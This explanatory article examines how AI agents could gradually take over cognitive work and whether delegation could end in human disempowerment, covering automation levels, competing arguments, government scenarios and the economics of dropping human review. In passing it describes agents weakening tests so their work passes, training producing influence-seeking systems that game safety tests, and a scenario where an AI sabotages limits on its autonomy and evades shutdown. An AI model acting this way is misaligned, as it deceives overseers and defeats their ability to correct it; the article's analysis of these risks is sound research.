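# How AI systems could enter society as cognitive labour and gradually gain autonomy

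## What the gradual-integration scenario says

The gradual-integration scenario is a hypothesis about how artificial intelligence (AI) could come to do much of a society's cognitive labour, meaning work that consists mainly of thinking, such as programming, analysis, design and research. AI systems enter as fast workers with narrow abilities, mainly in engineering and science. Where they do well, people give them larger pieces of work and check each piece less closely. Although no machine seizes control in this scenario, some researchers argue that it could end with people unable to steer their own institutions, an outcome they call gradual disempowerment. Others expect the process to stall, or to leave people in charge of what AI systems are used for.

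Most of these systems are AI agents. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent pursues a goal through a series of actions with software tools, such as opening files, running programs, reading error messages and trying again. Programming suits agents because the work already happens on a computer and a test can often show within seconds whether code works. Programming is also a large part of AI research, which gives AI companies a reason to be the first to use their own agents. The forum post *Four views of AI automation* opens with the claim that every serious AI lab wants to automate itself.

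### The sequence

In the first stage, an AI system does narrow tasks faster than a person would. Somebody breaks a job into pieces, gives the system one piece and fits the result back in. In the second stage, the system does a whole task, and a person approves the result before it has any effect. In the third stage, the system works through long projects by itself, and people handle only the cases that it flags or that trigger a rule. In the fourth stage, it helps choose the goals: which problems matter, which projects deserve money and what would count as success.

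The movement from one stage to the next comes partly from better models and partly from a shortage of human attention. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slow parts take up most of the time. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, human code review has already become the slow part, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found the same pressure outside the engineering teams in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and staff have started building tools to monitor the agents instead.

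A firm whose agents produce work faster than its staff can read it can either slow the agents down or leave some of the work unread. The scenario assumes that most firms will eventually leave some unread. Anthropic is an extreme case, though, because its staff have rebuilt their work around AI and it sells the product. A tax office may feel far less pressure to leave work unread.

### Labour that a firm can copy

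Unlike a company's best engineer, an AI model can be duplicated exactly, and running another copy requires only more computing power. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Wilmers and colleagues put the hours of interactive agents at six times those of employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist worldwide, assuming they run on cheap models. This bound covers only the supply of agents and does not estimate how many would find useful work.

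Copies of an AI model share its flaws as well as its skills, so two copies reviewing the same work are more likely than two human reviewers to miss the same thing. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) suggest that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated.

Agents also work in parallel and at night, so headcount is a poor measure of the labour they add. The forum post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* measures it as speed. By this definition, AI accelerates a company's research labour fivefold if, with a computing budget for AI assistance equal to total salaries, it is as useful as having every employee work five times faster. Research itself would not go five times faster, because labour is only one of its inputs. For example, an experiment that needs a month on a large cluster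 of chips would still take a month.

The least familiar property of this labour is its unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's own agents, working unaided, succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the software that delivers finished models to users. Managers usually give a junior colleague who handles one job well a harder, related job. This approach misleads with agents, because they may fail at the related job three times in four. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

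### What a system can do and what it may do

Capability is what a system can do if allowed to try. Autonomy is how much it decides and does without human direction or approval, which depends on its permissions as much as on the model. Suppose two firms use the same model, but one lets it read the code and suggest changes, while the other lets it release changes to customers overnight. The model is equally capable in both firms but has more autonomy in the second. Sienicki and Sienicki count access to outside systems as a further condition, separate from both capability and autonomy.

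A strong model can be required to get a person's approval for every step, while a weak one runs unattended because nobody thought about it, which is the worse situation. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) treats autonomy as something an engineer sets for each task, low to limit risk and keep mistakes reversible, and higher for explicit, well-defined jobs. In Osmani's account, a high setting is defensible because of verification, meaning whatever checks would catch a bad result.

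Definitions of "automated" work often conflate what AI can do with what it is allowed to do without human approval. The blog Planned Obsolescence counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and see its technical progress slow by less than 25%. This definition covers only capability, so a company could meet it while its technical staff still approved every change.

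Another distinction is between execution decisions, about how to do a task that somebody has already set, and planning decisions, about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Researchers interviewed in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* expected AI to automate engineering before idea generation. OpenAI's experience two years later roughly fits that expectation. Agents there still struggle with research judgment and experiment planning, according to TechRadar's summary, and people supply the direction.

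However, the boundary between planning and execution is not strict. An agent that spends days on a project makes hundreds of small execution choices, and together these can determine the approach, even though nobody chose to hand that planning decision to the agent.

### Epoch AI's automation levels

The scale now most often used to describe degrees of delegation precisely comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. O\*NET's entries are too broad for following AI research, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has adopted the scale and writes the levels as AL0 to AL5.

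| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nobody uses AI for the task, or it adds nothing. |
| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a write-up. It does not change how the work happens or who does it. |
| AL2, assists | AI brings a meaningful speed-up or improvement to parts of the task. The person mostly drives, and reviews everything. |
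| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction. The person still makes the calls and stitches the pieces together. |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. The person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. |
| AL5, autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. |

Better models alone can bring about the lower steps, but moving from AL4 to AL5 also requires someone to decide that a person no longer needs to approve the output. Definitions of AL5 vary. Epoch AI allows "little" human involvement, while in Anthropic's usage, as Mint describes it, an AL5 system would find a problem, decide how to address it, build and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involvement. By that stricter standard, Anthropic put none of its measured AI research at AL5 in August 2026, and 26% at AL4.

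Levels apply to individual tasks rather than to models or companies, which matters for the scenario's last stage. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists Epoch AI's six categories of work: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Choosing goals falls under Decide, so it is one of the tasks being rated, not the highest level of the scale. A company could reach AL5 on every task under Run and stay at AL1 on every task under Decide, in which case people would do almost none of the work but still choose all of it. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective, and two raters could easily disagree over whether a person "directs closely" or "supervises".

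### One team's bugs

A hypothetical team of eight programmers maintains the payment software of an online shop. Customers report that the shop sometimes charges them twice.

While AI does only narrow tasks, the team's leader picks this bug from the list and gives it to a programmer. The programmer asks an AI system what might cause a double charge, or accepts a few lines of code that it suggests as they type. This is AL1 or AL2. The programmer checks every line and can stop the work by closing a window. If the repair makes things worse, the programmer is accountable to the team, and the shop to its customers. In *Albertson's Agentic Leverage Curve*, a six-stage account of how software teams adopt agents, Gillen says the typical failure at this point is accepting suggestions without reading them.

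Next the team hands over whole tasks. The leader still chooses the bug, but now passes the customer's complaint straight to an agent, which searches the code, finds that a slow connection makes the payment request go out twice, writes a correction, runs the tests and submits the change. The task is at AL3 if a programmer steers the agent throughout, and at AL4 if one request is enough. A programmer can halt the agent at any moment, and no change reaches customers until a programmer has read and accepted it. Responsibility for errors shifts slightly, to a reviewer who vouches for code that somebody would once have had to write and therefore understand. Gillen uses the term "approval fatigue" for what goes wrong when a person has to watch every action.

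Then the team stops assigning bugs and instead writes a standing instruction to keep payment errors below a set rate. Each new complaint starts an agent, and several agents work at once. Automated tests and a second set of agents check the changes, and routine ones go live. A person sees only the changes that a rule flags, such as any change to the refund code. Osmani describes a manager agent of this type, which delegates to helpers, continuously checks their output and brings back only the decisions a human must make.

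Incoming complaints now determine the task, under rules the team wrote. The team can still switch everything off, but it has to notice a reason to do so. Switching off also gets harder each month, because complaints would pile up and fewer of the eight programmers know the code. When a faulty change gets through, no person has read it, and whoever designed or approved the rules is responsible.

One typical fault that Gillen lists for agents working towards a set definition of done is weakening a test so that their work passes. An agent that does this changes what counts as finished. That is a planning decision, which the team thought it had kept, even though it looks like an execution decision about how to complete a task.

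Finally, the agents help to set the goals. They have read every complaint for two years, so the leader asks them what the team should do next quarter. They propose rebuilding the checkout page and leaving the remaining double charges alone, since these are rare. The leader agrees. Formally, a person has chosen the task, and the shop's managers are still responsible for the choice. But the choice is much harder to check than a line of code, because its results will show only after months, in sales figures that the agents probably compile. The managers can veto the plan, but the veto is of little use because they have no alternative plan and no staff who know enough to draw one up. This arrangement is AL4 on a planning task.

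In all four stages, people formally keep the right to choose and the right to stop. The stages differ in how much people would have to know and give up to use either right.

### Sudden takeover, and AI that remains a tool

In the better-known story of losing control to AI, a single system becomes far more capable than its makers expected, escapes their supervision and acts against them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this story from the gradual one by its structure. In an acute catastrophe, a hazardous process has effects in the world, spreads, and withstands attempts to interrupt it. In the gradual version, people first transfer consequential authority to AI, then meaningful human agency erodes, and finally the realistic means of recovering it disappear. Each step needs its own evidence, and delegation by itself establishes only the first. People who have delegated a great deal may still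 have the right to decide, other suppliers, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The online shop, for instance, could hire programmers.

Gradual integration could also lead to rapid change, because AI research is among the work that companies are delegating to AI systems. If these systems came to develop more capable successors, which then did the same, progress could speed up sharply. This is called recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme versions of it may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Steady progress so far is therefore weak evidence against a sudden acceleration.

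Others expect AI to remain a tool. In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, François Chollet distinguishes between software that automates tasks by encoding human skills, software that helps people think and decide, and artificial minds that set their own goals. Chollet places nearly all AI in the first group, regards the third as science fiction, and argues that improving automation will never produce autonomous minds, just as better clocks do not lead to a time machine. Chollet wrote the essay when driverless taxis were just starting in San Francisco, and part of it is now out of date. It says that AI could not adapt to situations its creators had not planned for, but by October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

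The rest of the argument is stronger, but it doesn't apply to the gradual scenario, because no step in that scenario requires a machine with a will of its own. The agents in the online shop came to make most of the decisions without wanting anything.

A stronger case for the tool view is that people can hand over nearly all of the execution and keep the planning. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sketches three possible futures. In one, efficiency gains continue while humans keep control of direction, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic sees itself on this path. In another, the trend stalls because the curves flatten or energy and chips run short, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely since it sees no flattening yet. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has a product to sell, so it is not a neutral judge of which path it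 is on. But the path where humans keep control is coherent, and the disagreement between it and the dangerous form of the scenario is about whether people will keep making the planning decisions once AI does the execution.

### An order that need not hold

The sequence is a hypothesis about a typical order of events, and real organisations need not follow it. The payment team might be at two stages at once, letting agents release changes to the help pages without review while a person approves every change to refunds. After a bad release, it might go back to approving everything. Stages can also arrive out of order. For example, a manager may ask a chatbot for a strategy long before trusting any agent to fix a bug. To allow for this, Epoch AI split a task on its list wherever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times.

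Both the list and the sequence call for caution because they start from the way people work now. Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss that progress. An account of AI moving up step by step through human jobs would miss it too.

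## Arguments that gradual delegation could end in loss of control

People who hand work to AI systems usually keep the right to take it back, so anyone who thinks delegation could end badly has to explain why people would not use that right. Christiano (2019) offered an early explanation in *What failure looks like*, a forum post that rejects the picture of a malicious AI system taking its makers by surprise. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts more weight on competition between firms and between armies, and on the loss of human skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

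### Goals that people can measure

Christiano begins with the example of a voter called Bob. An AI system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, trying many messages and measuring which ones work. It cannot learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure whether that help worked.

Machine learning widens the gap between tasks whose results are easy to measure and tasks whose results are hard to measure, so a society that delegates more work gets more of what it can measure. If a city rewards its automated police for lower reported crime, they may suppress complaints. An agent that weakens a test so that its own code passes is a small example of the same problem. At first, people notice such failures and choose a better measure. As the systems grow more complex, choosing the measure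 also becomes too hard for people, so they delegate that too and judge the result by yet another measure.

People may never agree on a moment of failure. They would get richer for a while, and the early signs would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. The post gives no data for these claims, and its weakest step is the prediction that fixing bad measures will become too hard for people. Governments and firms already work with bad measures and often fix them. Whether they could continue to do so depends on whether anyone outside the delegated system can still see what it is doing.

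### Competition against people in the loop

Waiting for a person's approval takes time. The argument from competition builds on that delay:

1. An organisation works faster or more cheaply when its AI systems act without waiting for approval.
2. Some organisations will accept the added risk to get this advantage.
3. Organisations that keep people in the loop then lose customers, investment or wars to those that do not.
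4. No rule binds all the competitors at once.

If all of this holds, human approval disappears even where most of the competitors would rather have kept it.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a military leader who estimates a 10% chance of losing control of more autonomous weapons, but a 99% chance of losing a war without them. Such a leader may accept the 10% risk, even if losing control could mean human extinction. In an accompanying story, rival armies automate retaliation because human officers respond too slowly. One system falsely detects an attack, and the resulting war ends before anyone understands how it started.

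Their commercial evidence comes from industrial disasters. Under pressure from foreign carmakers, Ford planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people. These cases show that competition can push firms to skimp on safety, but they are weaker evidence that careful firms lose to careless ones, because a jury later held Ford liable for deaths and injuries.

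The size of the advantage is also uncertain, since unchecked work is cheap only if its mistakes cost little. Some of the advantage comes from law rather than technology. Employers of people have to observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while AI systems, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, face few equivalent rules or costs. Legislators could change that, but a country that did so alone would risk losing business to other countries, so the argument depends heavily on the absence of a common rule.

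### Skills that people stop learning

People learn a skill because they expect to need it, and they keep it by using it. When they delegate work to AI systems, they lose that practice. Firms and students who expect to delegate the work may stop investing in the skill before any AI system has mastered it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Yet people need much the same skill to check an AI system's work, or to do the work themselves when the system fails. So the more people delegate, the less able they are to reverse the delegation, even though they keep the legal right to do so.

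Hendrycks and colleagues call the end of this process enfeeblement. In their account, no one is forced into it. As society's problems become more complex and move faster, partly because of AI, the practical response each time is to rely on AI a little more.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined a world that had already delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. He argued that people could not undo this because they would have no other way of getting the work done and because the AI workers could stop them. Only the second reason depends on the AI workers being willing to resist, so people would be unable to reverse the delegation even if every AI worker were loyal.

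Calculators are a counterexample to the argument that losing skills leads to losing control. They took over arithmetic, but people still understood what to calculate and why. Kulveit and colleagues use the same example to argue that AI is different, because AI systems increasingly do the higher-level reasoning as well. The argument from lost skills therefore depends on people giving up planning decisions and not only execution. A firm whose staff can no longer write code still has control if they know what the software must do and can tell when it fails.

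### Institutions that no longer need people

The most original part of Kulveit and colleagues' paper concerns why institutions serve people at all:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, buying and striking, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and cooperation.
2. AI systems could supply most of that labour and cooperation.
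3. Deliberate steering loses much of its force once institutions no longer depend on the people doing it.

The conclusion is that institutions could drift away from what people want, and people would have little leverage to pull them back.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. What people buy influences what gets produced, and most people can buy things because somebody needs their work. If AI systems did that work, the money would by default go elsewhere, and production would shift to match how it was spent. States also need people as taxpayers, as officials and as soldiers who can refuse orders.

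The nearest thing to evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. Such states can also become less responsive to them. Norway fits this argument less well because it has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, the oil replaced only part of its tax revenue, and it still needs nurses, soldiers and civil servants. No state has yet tried to do without nearly all such workers, so the argument is untested, though plausible.

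Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the profits from AI to pay everybody an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. The government would no longer need revenue from its citizens, who would depend on it for their living. Kulveit and colleagues expect other remedies to face similar problems, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

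In the milder version of this loss of control, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the extreme version, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The extreme version also assumes that whoever or whatever controls the resources would let people go without. People's declining influence makes that possible, but the paper gives much less reason to think it likely.

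### Obedient systems and misaligned ones

These arguments lead to two endings. In one, each AI system does what its operator wants, but people collectively still lose influence. For example, AI agents might raise one firm's profits, cut another's costs, and help a ministry process claims faster. Every operator is satisfied, but nobody chose the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues describe this ending when they write that drift can occur while each AI system successfully follows its local instructions.

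If AI systems obey their owners, the owners keep their influence, so at first a few people hold most of the power. The owners would lose that power too only if overruling their AI systems for reasons other than profit put them at a disadvantage against competitors who never did so. That may be true in a fiercely competitive market, but it is less plausible for a monopolist or a government without serious rivals.

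In the misaligned ending, some AI systems pursue something other than what their operators intend, first gaining trust and resources and later acting against people. Christiano explains how this could happen without anyone designing it. Many ways of behaving are tried during training, and those that score well are kept. A system that seeks influence would also score well, because good performance leads to wider use, so it is hard to separate in training from a system that simply does the task. Once in use, it would provide valuable services and give sensible advice. Tests for good behaviour would not remove it, since passing them is another way to gain influence.

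Society may eventually depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. AI systems would then no longer benefit from behaving well. During a war or a serious cyberattack, a few systems could go wrong and set off failures in others, leaving people unable to regain control. People could also lose control quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that it has no effect. Small failures along the way would serve as warnings, but if people fix them promptly, they may never see a medium-sized failure that alarms them enough to pay for a real solution.

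Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Such systems could be common, because a great many goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score.

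Hendrycks and colleagues argue that market competition could lead to a similar outcome. Natural selection, they argue, works wherever individuals vary, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI models vary, developers build new models from successful old ones, and firms copy whatever sells. They conclude that selection should favour "selfish" systems, meaning those that expand AI's influence to people's detriment. This definition is very broad. It covers a system that merely automates a job, and one that people hesitate to switch off because a power grid relies on it, so evidence that the market favours selfish systems would not show that it favours deceitful ones.

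| Premise | Obedient ending | Misaligned ending |
|---|---|---|
| Competition punishes those who keep people in the loop | Needed | Speeds up the handover, but convenience might be enough |
| AI replaces human labour across most of the economy and the state | Needed | Not needed if a few critical systems give enough power |
| Institutions serve people largely because they depend on them | Needed | Not needed |
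| People lose the skills to take the work back | Makes the loss harder to reverse | Makes recovery harder |
| Training or selection produces harmful goals that tests miss | Not needed | Needed |
| AI systems gain enough access to resist correction | Not needed | Needed |

Christiano presents both the story about measurable goals and the story about influence-seeking as what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Yet the story about measurable goals resembles the obedient ending, and intent alignment would not rule that ending out. Success would largely remove the misaligned ending, but it might hasten the obedient one, because people delegate more to systems they can trust.

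### AI as a set of services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) objects to modelling very capable AI as a mind with goals of its own, an abstraction that researchers first developed as an idealised model of human decision-makers. It starts instead from how people produce AI systems and what the systems do, which is to provide services by performing tasks. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines such a service as one that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program fits the definition because it takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. On this view, a society could automate nearly every task, including AI research, without building anything that pursues an open-ended goal.

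The spread of agents has weakened this view as a forecast. Developers now train one general model and adapt it to thousands of tasks, so the limits come from the instructions and permissions people set rather than from the model. Customers also want open-ended help. For example, the online shop's instruction to keep payment errors below a set rate has no end date.

Bounded services have held up better as a way of designing AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, describes agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents had a great deal of freedom within a bounded task.

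Bounds of this kind help mainly against the misaligned ending, because a system that must hand over its result and stop has few chances to gather money or access. But an economy of perfectly bounded services could still run without human workers, and institutions would then need people as little as they do in the obedient ending.

François Chollet claims that better automation never turns into an autonomous mind. This counts against the scenario in which AI systems are misaligned, at least if hidden goals require something like a mind, but not against the one in which humans lose control even though the systems stay obedient. Christiano's account suggests that hidden goals do not require a mind, because training could produce influence-seeking behaviour by accident if that behaviour scores well.

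The record of AI agents so far does not settle whether gradual delegation could end in loss of control. Agents work for hours without direction, and some have exceeded their permissions, but several of those were pursuing tasks that people had given them rather than goals of their own.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes a different part of the argument in the paper *Why do we need social singularity?* Feedback is positive when a change causes more of the same change, and negative when the change triggers something that holds it back, as when a warming room makes a thermostat switch off the heating. Jedlička finds only positive feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account, and in a related scenario by Kasirzadeh in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. In Jedlička's view, both describe a society that slides towards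 disaster without meaningful opposition because they leave out collective resistance, a form of negative feedback.

People resist AI because of what they believe it is doing to them, whether or not they are right. Movements turn these beliefs into common demands, and organised groups force firms and governments to change course. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data and the American screenwriters' 2023 campaign for protection from AI as precursors of larger resistance. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them to organise.

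Jedlička also expects opponents of AI who have lost jobs or autonomy to face a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI companies and their suppliers. People could take either side for personal reasons, since some grow attached to AI companions and others rebel against systems that seem to restrict their freedom.

Gradual delegation is unlikely to cause a single global loss of control, because its outcome may vary by region. The European Union, China and the United States have different institutions and are already adopting AI at different speeds. Early decisions can also determine later ones, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did when it settled a dispute over incompatible railway gauges.

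The paper calls the turning point a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation of extremely powerful AI and strong enough to redirect AI development. It could happen before such AI exists. If people widely believed a prediction of disempowerment, they could therefore redirect AI development and prevent it.

A defender of the gradual argument can concede much of this and still reply that delegation weakens both strikes and uprisings. Strikes work because somebody needs the strikers, and uprisings often succeed when soldiers refuse to suppress them. Kulveit and colleagues discuss how an automated security force could predict unrest and shut it down, with no human officers who might disobey. Differences between countries may not prevent a loss of control either. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, and even some states that substantially slow AI down,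 but he also expects those states to fall behind economically and militarily.

Kulveit and colleagues describe where ordinary incentives lead if nobody changes them. They say that intervention is still possible and propose measures such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, so the criticism that their argument treats the effects of technology as inevitable is only partly fair.

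Jedlička also narrows the disagreement by conceding that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that having escaped earlier technological traps does not guarantee that societies will escape this one.

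The critique is convincing against the claim that people would lose control smoothly and without resisting. It does not show that resistance would succeed, or under what conditions it would. Timing is probably the most important condition. Workers who organise while firms and armies still need them can withhold their labour. If they wait until AI systems can replace them, they will have only their votes and their numbers, and the argument about institutions gives reasons to doubt that these would be enough.

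### Futures with different amounts of delegation

Anthropic describes three possible futures: a stall, compounding gains under human direction, and full recursive self-improvement. They differ in what keeps people in charge of planning. In a stall, people may keep choosing the problems only because models never learn to do it well. Delegation would still spread, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. If gains compound, people still choose the direction, and they work with AI systems to build tools to check whether they can trust the systems' output.

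Under full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would also take over the planning of AI research, and people would mostly oversee and verify the work of an AI-run laboratory. Anthropic is least sure what would happen to alignment in this scenario. The models might solve alignment themselves, or the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less well understood with each generation until people lost control.

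If gains compound as Anthropic expects, people may not do the planning for long. The same essay suggests that research judgment could be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. Planning would then stay with people only if they chose to keep it, and competition would discourage that choice. Scientific American reported the company's view that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification is the hard part, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead.

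The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separates capability from delegation more clearly. It scores five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six axes. The adoption axis covers both how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they grant it, and even a score of 1 means widespread use.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | They set goals, make sensitive judgments and check on agents periodically. |
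| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | They still frame problems and check results, but agents often have wide access and autonomy. |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | They review outputs, manage relationships and set high-level strategy. |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | They approve high-level strategy, and overrule AI less and less. |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | They formally approve major decisions that they struggle to understand. |

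Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful scenarios to compare because AI has almost the same abilities in both. It can do most of a remote worker's tasks and complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, economic pressure displaces them, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. The office built the scenarios on the assumption that institutions determine how fast AI displaces people, so the comparison illustrates that view but is not independent evidence for it.

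Transformation Economy resembles the early stage of the obedient ending. AI systems generally act as their operators intend, but human influence over decisions still erodes. In its outlook to 2040, the Government Office for Science adds that people would probably become increasingly disempowered even if the systems stayed secure. Take-Off is close to the full misaligned ending. A leading system has acquired hidden goals during training, sabotages attempts to limit its autonomy and controls critical systems. Loss of control does not require very high capability. In Open Frontier, where capability scores only 1, operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown.

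In Augmented Growth, many workers' cognitive skills decay even though people remain in the loop, and some cannot do their jobs when the AI fails. The office warns that the legal and social barriers might not last beyond 2030.

The office gives no probabilities and deliberately leaves out any action by the UK government, so the scenarios cannot show which future is likely. They make opposite assumptions about whether public resistance slows adoption. In Slow Burn, opposition deters some organisations from using AI, which brings little economic benefit at the time. In Transformation Economy, adoption reaches the top of the scale despite large protests and AI being the decisive political issue.

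## Economic models of delegation and the pace of change

The argument that competition drives out human approval holds only if unapproved work is cheaper. That depends on how often an agent fails, what a failure costs, what a check costs and how many failures it catches. These four quantities determine when a firm that counts only its own costs will stop checking. Economists have also modelled what happens to people whose tasks machines take over, and who gains when agents work alone instead of giving advice.

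### When checking stops paying

Let p be an agent's success rate, so that it fails on a share 1 − p of its tasks. A check costs c and catches a share d of the failures. A failure that nobody catches costs the operator L more than repairing it in time would have. An operator who never checks expects to lose (1 − p)L per task. An operator who always checks pays c and still loses (1 − p)(1 − d)L, because some failures slip through. Checking therefore pays if

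c < (1 − p)dL

The right-hand side is the loss that an average check prevents.

In an example with illustrative numbers, the online shop's payment team spends $100 to have a programmer check one change. The check catches 80% of the faults, and each missed fault costs the shop $2,000.

| Per task | p = 0.90, checked | p = 0.90, unchecked | p = 0.95, checked | p = 0.95, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
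| Cost of checking | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Expected loss from uncaught errors | $40 | $200 | $20 | $100 |
| Total cost to the shop | $140 | $200 | $120 | $100 |

At a success rate of 90%, a check prevents an average of $160 in losses, so it is worth its $100 cost. At 95% it prevents only $80, and the shop stops checking. By its own accounts the shop is right, since its total cost per task falls from $140 to $100. But the expected loss from uncaught errors rises from $40 to $100 per task, even though the agent fails half as often. Out of every hundred changes, five faulty ones now reach customers instead of two. The agent would need a success rate of 98% for its unchecked work to have as few errors as its checked work had at 90%.

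The decision depends on p and d only through the product (1 − p)d, which is the rate at which checks find something. If tired reviewers catch 40% of the faults instead of 80%, a check at p = 0.90 prevents only $80 in losses, and the shop again saves money by stopping the checks, even though the agent has not improved. The shop cannot tell from its records whether the agent has got better or the reviewers have got worse. In user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who read through a long list of an agent's steps overlooked small errors with large effects.

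Now suppose that each missed fault also costs customers $2,000, which the shop does not repay. At p = 0.95, a $100 check prevents an average of $160 of harm to the shop and its customers combined. The shop still stops checking because this saves it $20 per task, although its customers lose $80 per task. The shop's choice differs from the socially best one for success rates from 93.75% to about 96.9%. A law that made the shop pay for its customers' losses would remove this difference.

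Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same gap to open across the economy. They argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much less. AI products spread first where a person could judge the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. More and more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and firms that deploy it unverified keep the gains while others carry much of the risk. They want liability rules that put that risk back on the firm, and they distrust using AI to check AI. An AI reviewer lowers c, but it may also lower d if it shares the agent's blind spots. They also expect firms that automate entry-level work to train fewer of the experts who could check agents later, which would raise c and lower d.

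A similar conflict exists inside a firm, because the employee does the checking and the employer bears most of the loss from errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) therefore gives the employee and the employer separate payoffs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes reviewers who skim a change as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, and treats skimming as rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. The book draws on experiments in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

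### Checks that can be longer or shorter

The jump from $40 to $100 comes partly from treating a check as all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) lets the checker decide how long to look, and in this model losses never jump. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one, so each extra minute adds less to that chance than the minute before. As the AI improves, a well-informed checker spends less time on each draft, and the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same. If an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with when missed, that share is about 0.85%. Better AI lowers the share only once the AI's own error rate falls below it, at which point the checker stops checking.

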